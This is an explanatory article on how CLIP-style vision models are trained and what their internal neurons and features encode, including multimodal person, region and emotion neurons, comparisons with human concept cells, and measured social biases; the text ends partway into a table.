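# What the Internal Features of CLIP and Similar Vision Models Encode

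## How CLIP is trained and what counts as a feature

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for an image and its caption more similar. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The name now also covers later models of the same design.

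CLIP's image encoder has stayed in use longer than its text encoder. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, need an encoder to turn each picture into vectors for a language model. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes CLIP and its variant SigLIP as the most effective encoders for this purpose. Other systems use CLIP's embeddings to segment images or to generate them from text. Researchers are still adapting CLIP and SigLIP to new domains, as in *BiCLIP* (2026).

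Parts of the image network seem to respond more to what a picture is about (a country, death, a view from above) than to how the things in it look. To judge such claims, we need to know what the training rewards.

### Matching images to captions

Both encoders end in a vector of the same length, the embedding. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $x$ and $y$:

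$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity between an image vector and a caption vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, computes all $N^2$ similarities, and trains the model to pick the matching caption for each image and the matching image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

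Take a batch of three, with invented similarities:

| | "the harbour from above" | "three candles on a cake" | "an old graveyard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photo of a harbour | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Birthday cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Tombstones in fog | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

CLIP first multiplies every similarity by a scale $t$ (the inverse of the "temperature"), which training adjusts along with everything else. With $t=10$ the harbour row becomes 3, 1, 2. The softmax then turns the row into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the total, so the right caption gets

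$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1+e^2}=\frac{20.1}{30.2}\approx 0.67$$

and the other two get 0.09 and 0.24. The loss for this row is $-\ln 0.67\approx 0.41$. The other rows give 0.09 and 0.35, the three columns give 0.41, 0.07 and 0.41, and the average of all six is 0.29. Blind guessing among three would cost 1.10. For unit-length embeddings the general formula is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

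This loss pushes an image away from each wrong caption in proportion to the probability the model assigned to that caption, so most of the push comes from near misses. For example, training pushes the harbour photo away from the graveyard caption (0.24) almost three times as hard as from the cake caption (0.09).

OpenAI first tried training the network to predict the exact words of each caption. A transformer trained this way learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, the standard labelled image collection, three times slower than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Training the network to match images with captions, instead of predicting words, made learning another four times faster.

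SigLIP drops the multiple choice. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, ask a separate yes-or-no question about each of the $N^2$ pairs:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and $b$ is a learned bias. Captions no longer compete for a share of one total. Training starts from $t=10$ and $b=-10$. At these values, the harbour photo and its own caption score 3 − 10 = −7, which gives a loss of 7.0, while the harbour photo and the cake caption score −9, which gives a loss of about 0.0001. The bias starts so low because a batch of 32,768 contains 32,768 matches and more than a billion mismatches. With $b=-10$, the model initially gives an unrelated pair about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being a match, which is near the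 true rate. Without this bias, the mismatches would dominate the first training steps.

Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss performed clearly better at batch sizes below about 16,000, and that the gap closed at larger sizes. The choice of loss probably matters little for what the image encoder learns to represent. When Liu and colleagues trained an otherwise identical CLIP with the sigmoid loss, the average score of a vision-language model built on it fell from 41.4 to 40.8.

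### Classifying without training examples

A trained CLIP can sort images into classes for which it never had a labelled example. This is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog", embeds the sentences and the image, and picks the sentence most similar to the image. A softmax over the classes gives probabilities. *BiCLIP* describes the same softmax as the usual practice for SigLIP, where the bias $b$ cancels because it is equal for every class.

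Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50. The wording of the text affects accuracy because a class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" could mean either. Using the template alone added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. Zero-shot CLIP was weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car.

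"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" describes CLIP's text encoder, when used for zero-shot classification, as generating the weights of a linear classifier, with one text embedding per class. Any sentence therefore defines a direction in the embedding space that text shares with images, and researchers can use sentences to label directions found by other means.

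### Inside the image encoder

Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The encoder cuts the image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the "Base" size, and the encoder adds to it a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that corresponds to no patch and ends up summarizing the whole image.

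These 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its output to what is already there:

$$Z'=Z+\mathrm{Attention}(Z),\qquad Z_{\text{next}}=Z'+\mathrm{FeedForward}(Z')$$

Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step before each part.)

Only attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head assigns weights that sum to one across all positions, applies a linear transformation to the vectors at those positions, and writes their weighted sum back to the original position. Each layer of the Base model has 12 heads working in parallel. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately: it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each through a smooth threshold function called GELU, and compresses the result back to 768. The 12 layers together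 produce 36,864 of these intermediate numbers per position. The Large model has 24 layers, a width of 1,024, feed-forward layers of 4,096 and 16 heads per layer.

After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token and multiplies it by the final projection matrix to get the embedding. Each attention head and feed-forward layer only adds to the residual stream, so the embedding is a sum of their direct contributions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) base their analysis of attention heads on this fact in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*.

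OpenAI also trained five convolutional versions of CLIP, all variants of ResNet. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so each early unit depends on a small neighbourhood, whereas a transformer can combine distant patches from the first layer. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the first study of CLIP's neurons, used the convolutional models.

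### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron is one number in a network's internal activations, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for layers where the architecture singles out the individual numbers. The feed-forward layer qualifies because GELU acts on each of its 3,072 numbers separately. The residual stream doesn't qualify, because one could rotate every vector in it and undo the rotation in the weights that take those vectors as input. The model would behave identically, but a given entry would mean something different. In the residual stream, the sensible unit is therefore a direction, a fixed vector whose dot product with the activations measures how strongly the direction is present. A neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along a single axis.

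A feature is the property of the input that a neuron or direction responds to. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and settle on roughly a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they say they are not very attached to this definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, that changing the activation must also change the model's behaviour in the matching way. Many labels on CLIP's neurons come from inspecting the images that excite them. This can show what a neuron responds to, but it doesn't test whether changing its activation changes the model's behaviour as the label predicts.

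Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Features in these directions interfere with each other, since activating one looks like a faint activation of others. This does little harm if the features are rarely active together. For example, tombstones and sushi seldom appear in the same photograph, so their features can overlap.

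Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a signal of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour, which the network's nonlinearity has to filter out.

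Whether large networks do the same is less certain. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Single neurons do not account for everything CLIP can recognise. In its summary of the study by Goh and colleagues, OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photo came from San Francisco, yet the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that CLIP encoded the city as a direction in activation space or as something more complicated. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. In a blind comparison in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people judged these directions more interpretable than raw neurons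 at every layer.

The choice of layer also affects how interpretable single entries are. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) generated images to excite single entries of vectors inside vision transformers as strongly as possible. Entries in the 3,072-wide feed-forward layer gave recognisable pictures, while those in the 768-wide vectors inside the attention layers mostly gave high-frequency patterns. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to crowding, where too many features share too few dimensions. The same result would follow from the rotation argument without any crowding, because nothing in the 768-wide vectors ties a feature to a single entry.

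### What makes a feature conceptual

A feature is conceptual if it activates for images that share a meaning but look different, and does not activate for images that look similar but lack that meaning. The second condition is needed because a unit tuned to pale rounded shapes on a dark background would activate for many kinds of skulls and could be mistaken for a death feature, even though it would also activate for a bowl of eggs. The usual evidence, a gallery of the images that activate a neuron most strongly, cannot test this condition because it excludes images that do not activate the neuron.

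The test requires a label, and the choice of label can decide the result. OpenAI's best-known example is a neuron that fires for Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, photographs of spiders and the written word "spider". The neuron fails if its label is "Spider-Man", because real spiders then count as lookalikes that shouldn't activate it, but it passes if the label is "things to do with spiders".

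Conceptual features come in at least three kinds, and they differ in what ties the images together.

**Relations and quantities** include viewpoint, sequence and number. Ghiasi and colleagues found features in CLIP that seem to respond to an elevated vantage point, to a progression of images such as "before and after", and to many copies of one object. An aerial photo of a harbour and an overhead photo of a plate of food may have no object, colour or texture in common. Good lookalikes for testing these features are easy to devise. For viewpoint, one could use a photo of the same harbour from the quay, and for sequence, a collage of unrelated photos with equally sharp borders.

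**Themes**, such as music or morbidity, connect objects from the same part of life. A boombox and a record player don't look much alike, but such objects appear together in photographs, so a network might learn to group them from images alone.

For **cultural entities**, meaning people, countries and fictional characters, the link between image and name is mostly convention. For example, nothing in the shape of a face indicates the person's name. This suggests, but does not show, that cultural features depend most on captions and that theme features depend on them less.

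### Why captions should reward such features

The loss rewards whatever separates the right caption from the others in the batch, with no explicit term for concepts. In the three-image example, nouns are enough. If we add a photo of the same harbour taken from the quay, captioned "the harbour at low tide", the word "harbour" no longer separates the two harbour captions, but "from above" does. Training now works mostly on this distinction, because the loss pushes hardest against near misses. Ghiasi and colleagues make a similar argument, that matching captions requires features for prepositions and descriptive phrases as well as nouns. Training a classifier with one label for "bird" instead favours discarding the viewpoint.

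Zero-shot CLIP beat a classifier trained on ResNet-50 features by 14.5 points on Kinetics700, a collection of videos of human actions. Radford and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned about actions from the verbs in its captions, while ImageNet's labels mostly name objects.

According to Goh and colleagues, networks that process language tend to learn abstract topics. For the text and image embeddings to agree, either the text encoder must discard those topics or the image encoder must learn visual counterparts. They call the second outcome "inverse grounding". They add that captioning web images takes cultural knowledge, such as recognizing the sport, and perhaps the player, in a stadium photo. The training data also favored such topics, because OpenAI collected its image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 queries, including the names of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume.

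Contrastive training puts only limited pressure on CLIP to learn fine distinctions. OpenAI took at most 20,000 pairs per query, so a random batch of 32,768 from the 400 million pairs contains, on average, at most 1.6 pairs from any one query. Related queries add more harbours, but two pictures that differ only in viewpoint, or only in the number of candles, will rarely appear in the same batch, and many captions omit such details. This is consistent with CLIP's poor counting. The argument also shows only that captions give a reason to learn conceptual features, not whether a network could learn them without captions.

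### Models for comparison

To study how captions affect CLIP's features, researchers compare CLIP with vision models trained without captions. Some of these models learn to classify images using a fixed list of labels, usually the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If CLIP has a feature that these models lack, the captions may be the reason, but CLIP's larger and more varied set of training images may also explain the difference.

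DINO and its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3 are the usual comparison for CLIP because they use no text. They learn to produce matching outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image. However, the original DINO learned from far fewer images than CLIP, 1.28 million compared with 400 million. Counting repeats, Liu and colleagues put the totals at 384 million images for DINO and 12.8 billion for CLIP. They retrained both kinds of model on the same 10 million images to remove this difference.

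Masked autoencoders (MAE), which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021, also learn from images alone. Training hides most of an image's patches and teaches the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. This task favors learning what things look like, down to their texture, so a clean music or morbidity feature in such a model would be strong evidence that captions are unnecessary for learning such features.

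## Single neurons in the first CLIP models: people, places and emotions

Research on CLIP's internal features started from a comparison with the human brain. In 2005, neuroscientists reported individual brain cells that fired for photographs of one actress, a drawing of her and her written name. In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported that single neurons in CLIP's image encoder also respond to one subject across photographs, drawings and writing.

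### Cells for people in the human brain

The brain recordings came from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes also let researchers record individual cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. They later showed three to eight different pictures of each subject that had made a cell fire. They recorded 993 units, each of which was one cell or a few that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same subject.

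One unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and for the letters "Halle Berry". It did not fire for pictures of Catwoman that showed someone else, so the costume alone cannot explain the response. Another unit fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. It also fired for the words "Sydney Opera" but not for "Eiffel Tower". A resemblance between the buildings could explain why the unit fired for both of them, but not why it fired for the words.

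Only 8 of the 132 responsive units fired for both a subject and its written name. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) later found a larger share in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. Of the 314 units they recorded that each responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching name. Neuroscientists call such cells concept cells.

### The Spider-Man neuron

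Goh and colleagues studied four convolutional CLIP models, mainly RN50x4, whose last convolutional layer has about 2,560 neurons. Each of these neurons is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that excited each neuron most. Like the Halle Berry unit, it responds to costumes, drawings and writing.

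For contrast, the study shows a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older network trained on labelled photographs. The neuron responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. Because the comparison uses two selected neurons from very different networks, it illustrates a difference but doesn't explain it.

Goh and colleagues found neurons of this kind in every CLIP model they examined. The features of an early version that predicted captions word by word seemed much the same, so if captions produce these neurons, the contrastive loss is probably not essential. However, the study did not include a version of CLIP trained without captions, and they acknowledge that older vision models may contain similar neurons that nobody has noticed.

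### How to find out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. Goh and colleagues also drew English words as images, fed them to the image encoder and ranked the words by the neuron's response. For example, a neuron that responds to yellow things also responds to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

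The researchers also used feature visualisation, in which an optimiser builds an image that maximises the neuron's activation. This works badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the optimiser tends to blend them into nonsense or show only one. So the researchers developed a *faceted* version, which steers the image towards a chosen theme such as faces, architecture or text. They collected example images of the theme and trained a linear probe on an early layer to distinguish these from ordinary images. The optimiser then maximised the neuron's activation together with a score for the theme, which gave little weight to early-layer activity that had no effect on the neuron.

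With the face theme, images made to excite emotion neurons show smiling, crying or wide-eyed faces. These images show what kind of face excites each neuron, but they are not evidence that it responds mainly to faces, because the researcher chose the theme.

All of these methods show only what excites a neuron most. To cover the neuron's whole range of responses, the team divided it into equal steps, from the strongest inhibition to the strongest excitation, and drew the same number of images from each step. They had to search through millions of images to fill the extreme steps. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them.

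They did this with about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Of the images that produced activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% had to do with Trump. Associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron less strongly. Rainbow flags, the rapper Eminem, the video game Fortnite and Martin Luther King Jr. lowered its activation below zero.

Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers collected ten more for each topic from Google Images. These reliably gave values about three to six standard deviations below zero. The negative values describe what the neuron measures, but the rest of the network never receives them because the model's threshold function, ReLU, replaces them with zero.

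The 90% figure is the share of strong responses that were to pictures of Trump. The neuron could still respond weakly to many other pictures of him. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of Trump, and 220 images push the neuron above 30 standard deviations, 200 of which show Trump. Then 91% of the strong responses are to Trump, but the neuron responded strongly to only a fifth of his pictures. To check how strongly the neuron responds to a given person, the team searched for photographs of named people giving speeches and measured its typical response to each person. The ranking roughly followed how closely people associate each person with Trump.

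Blind labelling prevents the labeller from adjusting categories to fit the activations. However, one member of the team, Nick Cammarata, labelled more than 1,500 images for these studies, and the choice of categories drew on what the team already suspected about each neuron. A second labeller with no hypothesis would have strengthened the evidence.

Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons to estimate how common understandable ones are. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), meaning that they recognised a common subject. Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to several separate things that the researchers could make sense of, and 6% remained unexplained. The 76% includes ordinary object detectors, and nobody tested the neurons on lookalikes, so the share of *conceptual* neurons could be much lower.

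Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to things with similar names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. This could be left over from a stage of training when the model could not yet tell the words apart, but the researchers have not ruled out coincidence.

### People and places

The study sorts the neurons by hand into families. Some of them are:

| Family | Example of what excites a neuron |
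|---|---|
| People | Jesus Christ: crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him, his written name |
| Regions | A country: its place names, buildings, wildlife and position on a world map |
| Emotions | Surprise: wide-eyed faces, the text "OMG!" |
| Time | Morning: also pictures of breakfast |
| Counting | A certain number of copies of the same person or thing |
| Art styles | A way of drawing, rendering or photographing a picture |
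| Typography | Words that end in "-ing" |

Other families cover religions, holidays, brands, fictional universes, and traits such as age and gender.

CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than one neuron each. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Mike Pence. Which people have their own neuron varies between models, but it seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly people react to them. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

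Region neurons cover areas of very different sizes, from the northern hemisphere down to the US West Coast. Many of them fired for the matching part of a world map, even when the map had no labels. The visualisation of a South Africa neuron contained "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama, which the researchers had to look up.

The number of regional neurons can be estimated from the five words that excite each neuron most. For 64 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5%), all five words were explicitly geographic. This count misses neurons whose top words are less direct, such as "hockey" for a Canada neuron. Including them raises the estimate to about 4%, or up to 8% under a looser definition.

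RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. The team labelled more than 400 images for the one that responds most to the word "Ghana". Flags, country names and other national symbols gave the strongest responses, but the medium responses, which are much more common, mostly came from pictures of people of African descent. "Region" is therefore a fair label for the neuron's strongest responses, but its typical behaviour is closer to detecting ethnicity, which looking only at its top images would not have shown.

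### How neurons combine

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, yet CLIP can match pictures to the rarer words as well. Goh and colleagues explain this by combination. They simplify the end of the network by ignoring where in the image each neuron fires, so that the match between an image and a text becomes

$$\mathrm{score}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

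Here $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the neurons' activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given text, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ contains one weight per neuron. Activating a neuron with a large positive weight improves the match with that text.

For "bored", the important weights belong to a "relaxed" neuron and a "grumpy" neuron. Suppose these weights are 0.5 and 0.4 and no other neurons are active (the numbers are invented, and the example leaves out $\|x_{\text{text}}\|$, which is the same for every image):

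| Picture | Relaxed | Grumpy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dozing in a hammock | 3 | 0 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.50 |
| A furious face | 0 | 3 | 1.2 / 3 = 0.40 |
| A pupil slumped over a desk | 2 | 2 | 1.8 / 2.83 ≈ 0.64 |

The pupil is the best match for "bored". If the score were not divided by the length of the activation vector, a person who was relaxed enough would outscore the pupil. Dividing by the length makes the score depend on the mixture of the two activations, not on their overall strength.

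To find the real weights, the researchers put each emotion word into three sentences, such as "I am feeling bored". They fitted a classifier that uses only the few neurons best at telling the emotions apart, and removed by hand those that respond to bigrams (pairs of letters or words). Other results include jealousy as success plus grumpy, and surprise as celebration plus shock. When they compressed the weights for all the emotion words into two factors, these roughly matched pleasantness and arousal, the two scales psychologists often use to describe emotions.

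Because the formula is only an approximation, the researchers also tested the network directly. They gave it a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This shows that the neuron affects how well an image matches the word. But they raised only one neuron at a time, so the test doesn't cover combinations, such as the relaxed and grumpy neurons for "bored". It also doesn't show that photographs of bored people activate those two neurons.

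Combinations of a few neurons can also identify objects. The researchers trained a linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes that used only three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. This accuracy is low by modern standards but good for so few neurons.

The weights of this classifier also showed a hierarchy. One neuron for birds counted towards bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and another for string instruments counted towards guitars, violins and banjos. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy (a Labrador is a dog, and a dog is a mammal), but CLIP's training did not include that hierarchy. Goh and colleagues suggest that such hierarchies may be universal in learning systems. If so, this one is weak evidence that CLIP learned it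 from captions, because a network could also group birds by their appearance.

### Social associations

The same combinations contain undesirable associations. The weights for "accepted" include a neuron for LGBT symbols, those for "confident" include one for overweight people, and those for "pressured" include one for Asian culture.

Other associations appear within single neurons. OpenAI lists a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

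Goh and colleagues also measured how strongly the whole layer associates terrorism with Islam. They rendered words as images, recorded the activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 words, because all images of black text on white have a lot in common. "Terrorist" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that does not contain "terror". Without the subtraction, the similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was a misleading 0.98.

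Both associations turned up again in a newer model. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, used a collection of face photographs balanced by race and gender, so flags or deserts in the background could not explain the result. For a word $c$ and a group $G$, they computed

$$\frac{\text{mean similarity of }c\text{ to faces in }G-\text{mean similarity of }c\text{ to all other faces}}{\text{standard deviation of the similarity over all faces}}$$

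Hamidieh and colleagues applied this to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs. Of the crime words they tried, "terrorist" had the strongest association with Middle Eastern faces, a large one at 1.05 standard deviations. For Latino faces, "undocumented" was the top word about education and employment (0.64), and "immigrant" was the top word about geography and media portrayal, though that association was fairly weak (0.28). They measured final embeddings, so their results don't show whether single neurons still carry these associations.

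The training captions contain similar patterns. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in a public dataset that researchers use to train CLIP models. In images whose captions contain crime words, the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher than in the dataset as a whole, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of white people was 22% lower. Perceived ethnicity is a rough label, but the classifier agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

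For gender, Girrbach and colleagues connected the data to the models directly. They counted how often images captioned with a social category, such as "sailor", show only men or only women. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias between categories. They had too few examples to reach a conclusion about ethnicity. It is plausible that captions created the terrorism and immigration neurons, but no one has measured this link as Girrbach and colleagues did for gender.

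Making models bigger does not solve the problem of bias. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models, including SigLIP 2. One test asks for a person's hair colour in a collection where blond men are rare, and scores each model on the group it handles worst. When only model size changed, the larger model did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons. Training data predicted the results better than model size did. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a study of 131 CLIP models, also found that training data predicts how strongly a model associates social groups with pleasant or unpleasant concepts.

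Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, tested whether single components carry these associations by removing attention heads from a transformer CLIP. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. The researchers identified four heads near the end of the network that seemed to carry gender information, and replaced the output of each with its average. Their measure of gender bias, which runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.381 to 0.362. Removing four random heads from the same layers did not have this effect, so the identified heads do contribute to the bias, but most of it remained. They also found that removing a head can push predictions towards a different bias.

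Biased output can come from parts of a model other than its image encoder. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) studied SteerViT, which adds text-controlled layers to a frozen vision model and highlights the part of an image that best matches a prompt. They showed it groups of four people who differed only in race. With the image-only DINOv2 as the vision model, SteerViT selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words. With the caption-trained SigLIP, the difference was 4.5 points. Azizi and colleagues traced the bias to the added layers, even though the captions used to train those layers never included "criminal" or "thief". An audit of the output alone could have wrongly attributed the bias to DINOv2.

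### Topics or concepts

Goh and colleagues hesitate to call these neurons "concept neurons" because the term can lead people to read too much into them. They compare the neurons to topic features in language models, which respond to anything likely to come up in the same discussion. A neuron for a person responds most strongly to that person, but also to many related things. A neuron for Barack Obama also fires for Michelle Obama, and one for Hitler fires for Nazi symbols, historical documents and German food.

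Concept cells in the brain also respond to associated people, but more selectively. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. A topic neuron for *Rocky* would surely respond to Stallone, who played Rocky. Arruda and Quian Quiroga conclude that such cells store links from a person's own experience.

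Concept cells also take part in memory. Niediek and colleagues had patients learn a short story and then retell it. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the seconds before the matching picture appeared, while the patient was trying to recall it. CLIP's image encoder has no equivalent, because its activations depend only on the image it receives.

Even for the brain, Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against the idea of one cell per person. They had time to show each patient only about 90 pictures per session. If each cell responded to only one thing in the world, they would have been very unlikely to find a cell that responded to one of so few subjects. Most of the cells they found therefore probably also respond to things they never showed.

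Researchers also disagree about whether some of these cells respond to meaning at all. A recent study of the hippocampus and amygdala proposed that they track visual features that certain faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once, used a loose criterion for what counted as a response, and found responses too late to be part of visual perception. Quian Quiroga led the original 2005 study, so he has a stake in the answer. People who are associated with each other often look alike, which makes it hard to tell whether a cell responds to meaning or appearance. The same problem affects the labels on CLIP's neurons, but CLIP is much easier to test because researchers can show it as many lookalikes as they want.

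## Neurons in transformer CLIP models: viewpoint, sequence, quantity and theme

The neurons for people, countries and emotions came from convolutional CLIP models. A year later, Ghiasi and colleagues studied CLIP models built on vision transformers and reported five neurons that encode more abstract concepts. They concluded that training with captions gives a vision transformer features for prepositions such as "from above", for adjectives and for whole categories such as music. They did not see such features in transformers trained only to classify images.

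### Generating an image for a neuron

Ghiasi and colleagues used activation maximisation (another name for feature visualisation), starting from random noise. In a vision transformer, a neuron has a separate value for every patch of the image, so they maximise the sum over all patches $p$. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and image $x$, this is

$$S(x)=\sum_p f_{l,i,p}(x)$$

Without constraints, this usually produces a noisy pattern that excites the neuron but contains nothing a person can recognise. One remedy is to penalise total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas over speckle.

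The other remedy is to make sure that the image still excites the neuron after small changes. At every step, the method makes eight copies of the image, shifts each by up to 32 pixels in both directions, randomly changes its colours and adds random noise to every pixel. The full objective is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\sum_{k=1}^{8}\Big(S(T_k(x))-\lambda\,TV(T_k(x))\Big)$$

where $T_k$ stands for the random changes to copy $k$, $TV$ is the total variation, and $\lambda=0.00005$ sets the weight of the penalty. (The published formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, but the text describes the term as a penalty.) The optimisation runs for 400 steps, with new random changes at each step, and the added noise fades to zero by the end. One image takes at most 90 seconds on a single graphics card.

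The researchers then search ImageNet for the photographs that activate the neuron most and map which patches respond. For example, the generated image for one neuron in layer 5 looked like gravel. The top photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map showed a response to the road but not to the lizard. The photograph alone would not have shown which of the two the neuron responded to.

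These maps are useful because each patch mostly keeps its own content until the last layer. To show this, Ghiasi and colleagues took a transformer trained as a classifier and cut the class token off from the patches in all layers but the last. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.2% to 78.6%. In the last layer, the patches exchange so much information that using a single patch in place of the class token gave 75.8% accuracy on average. A map of a last-layer neuron therefore shows little about where its feature is in the image.

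Only the feed-forward neurons gave readable images. The vectors on which the procedure failed were the keys, queries and values, from which the attention heads compute their weights and outputs. Besides the crowding that Ghiasi and colleagues blame, the rotation argument could explain the failure, and for keys and queries it takes a simple form. A head's attention weights depend only on the dot product of a query $q$ and a key $k$, which stays the same under any rotation $R$:

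$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk)=q\cdot k$$

Crowding may still contribute, because the rotation argument applies equally to every layer, while the failed images were roughly meaningful in some early layers and got worse with depth.

### Five neurons and their rival explanations

Each of the five neurons comes with a generated image and a few photographs. For each neuron, the last column of this table adds a simpler feature that might excite it.

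| Proposed meaning | Generated image | Top photographs | Possible simpler feature |
|---|---|---|---|
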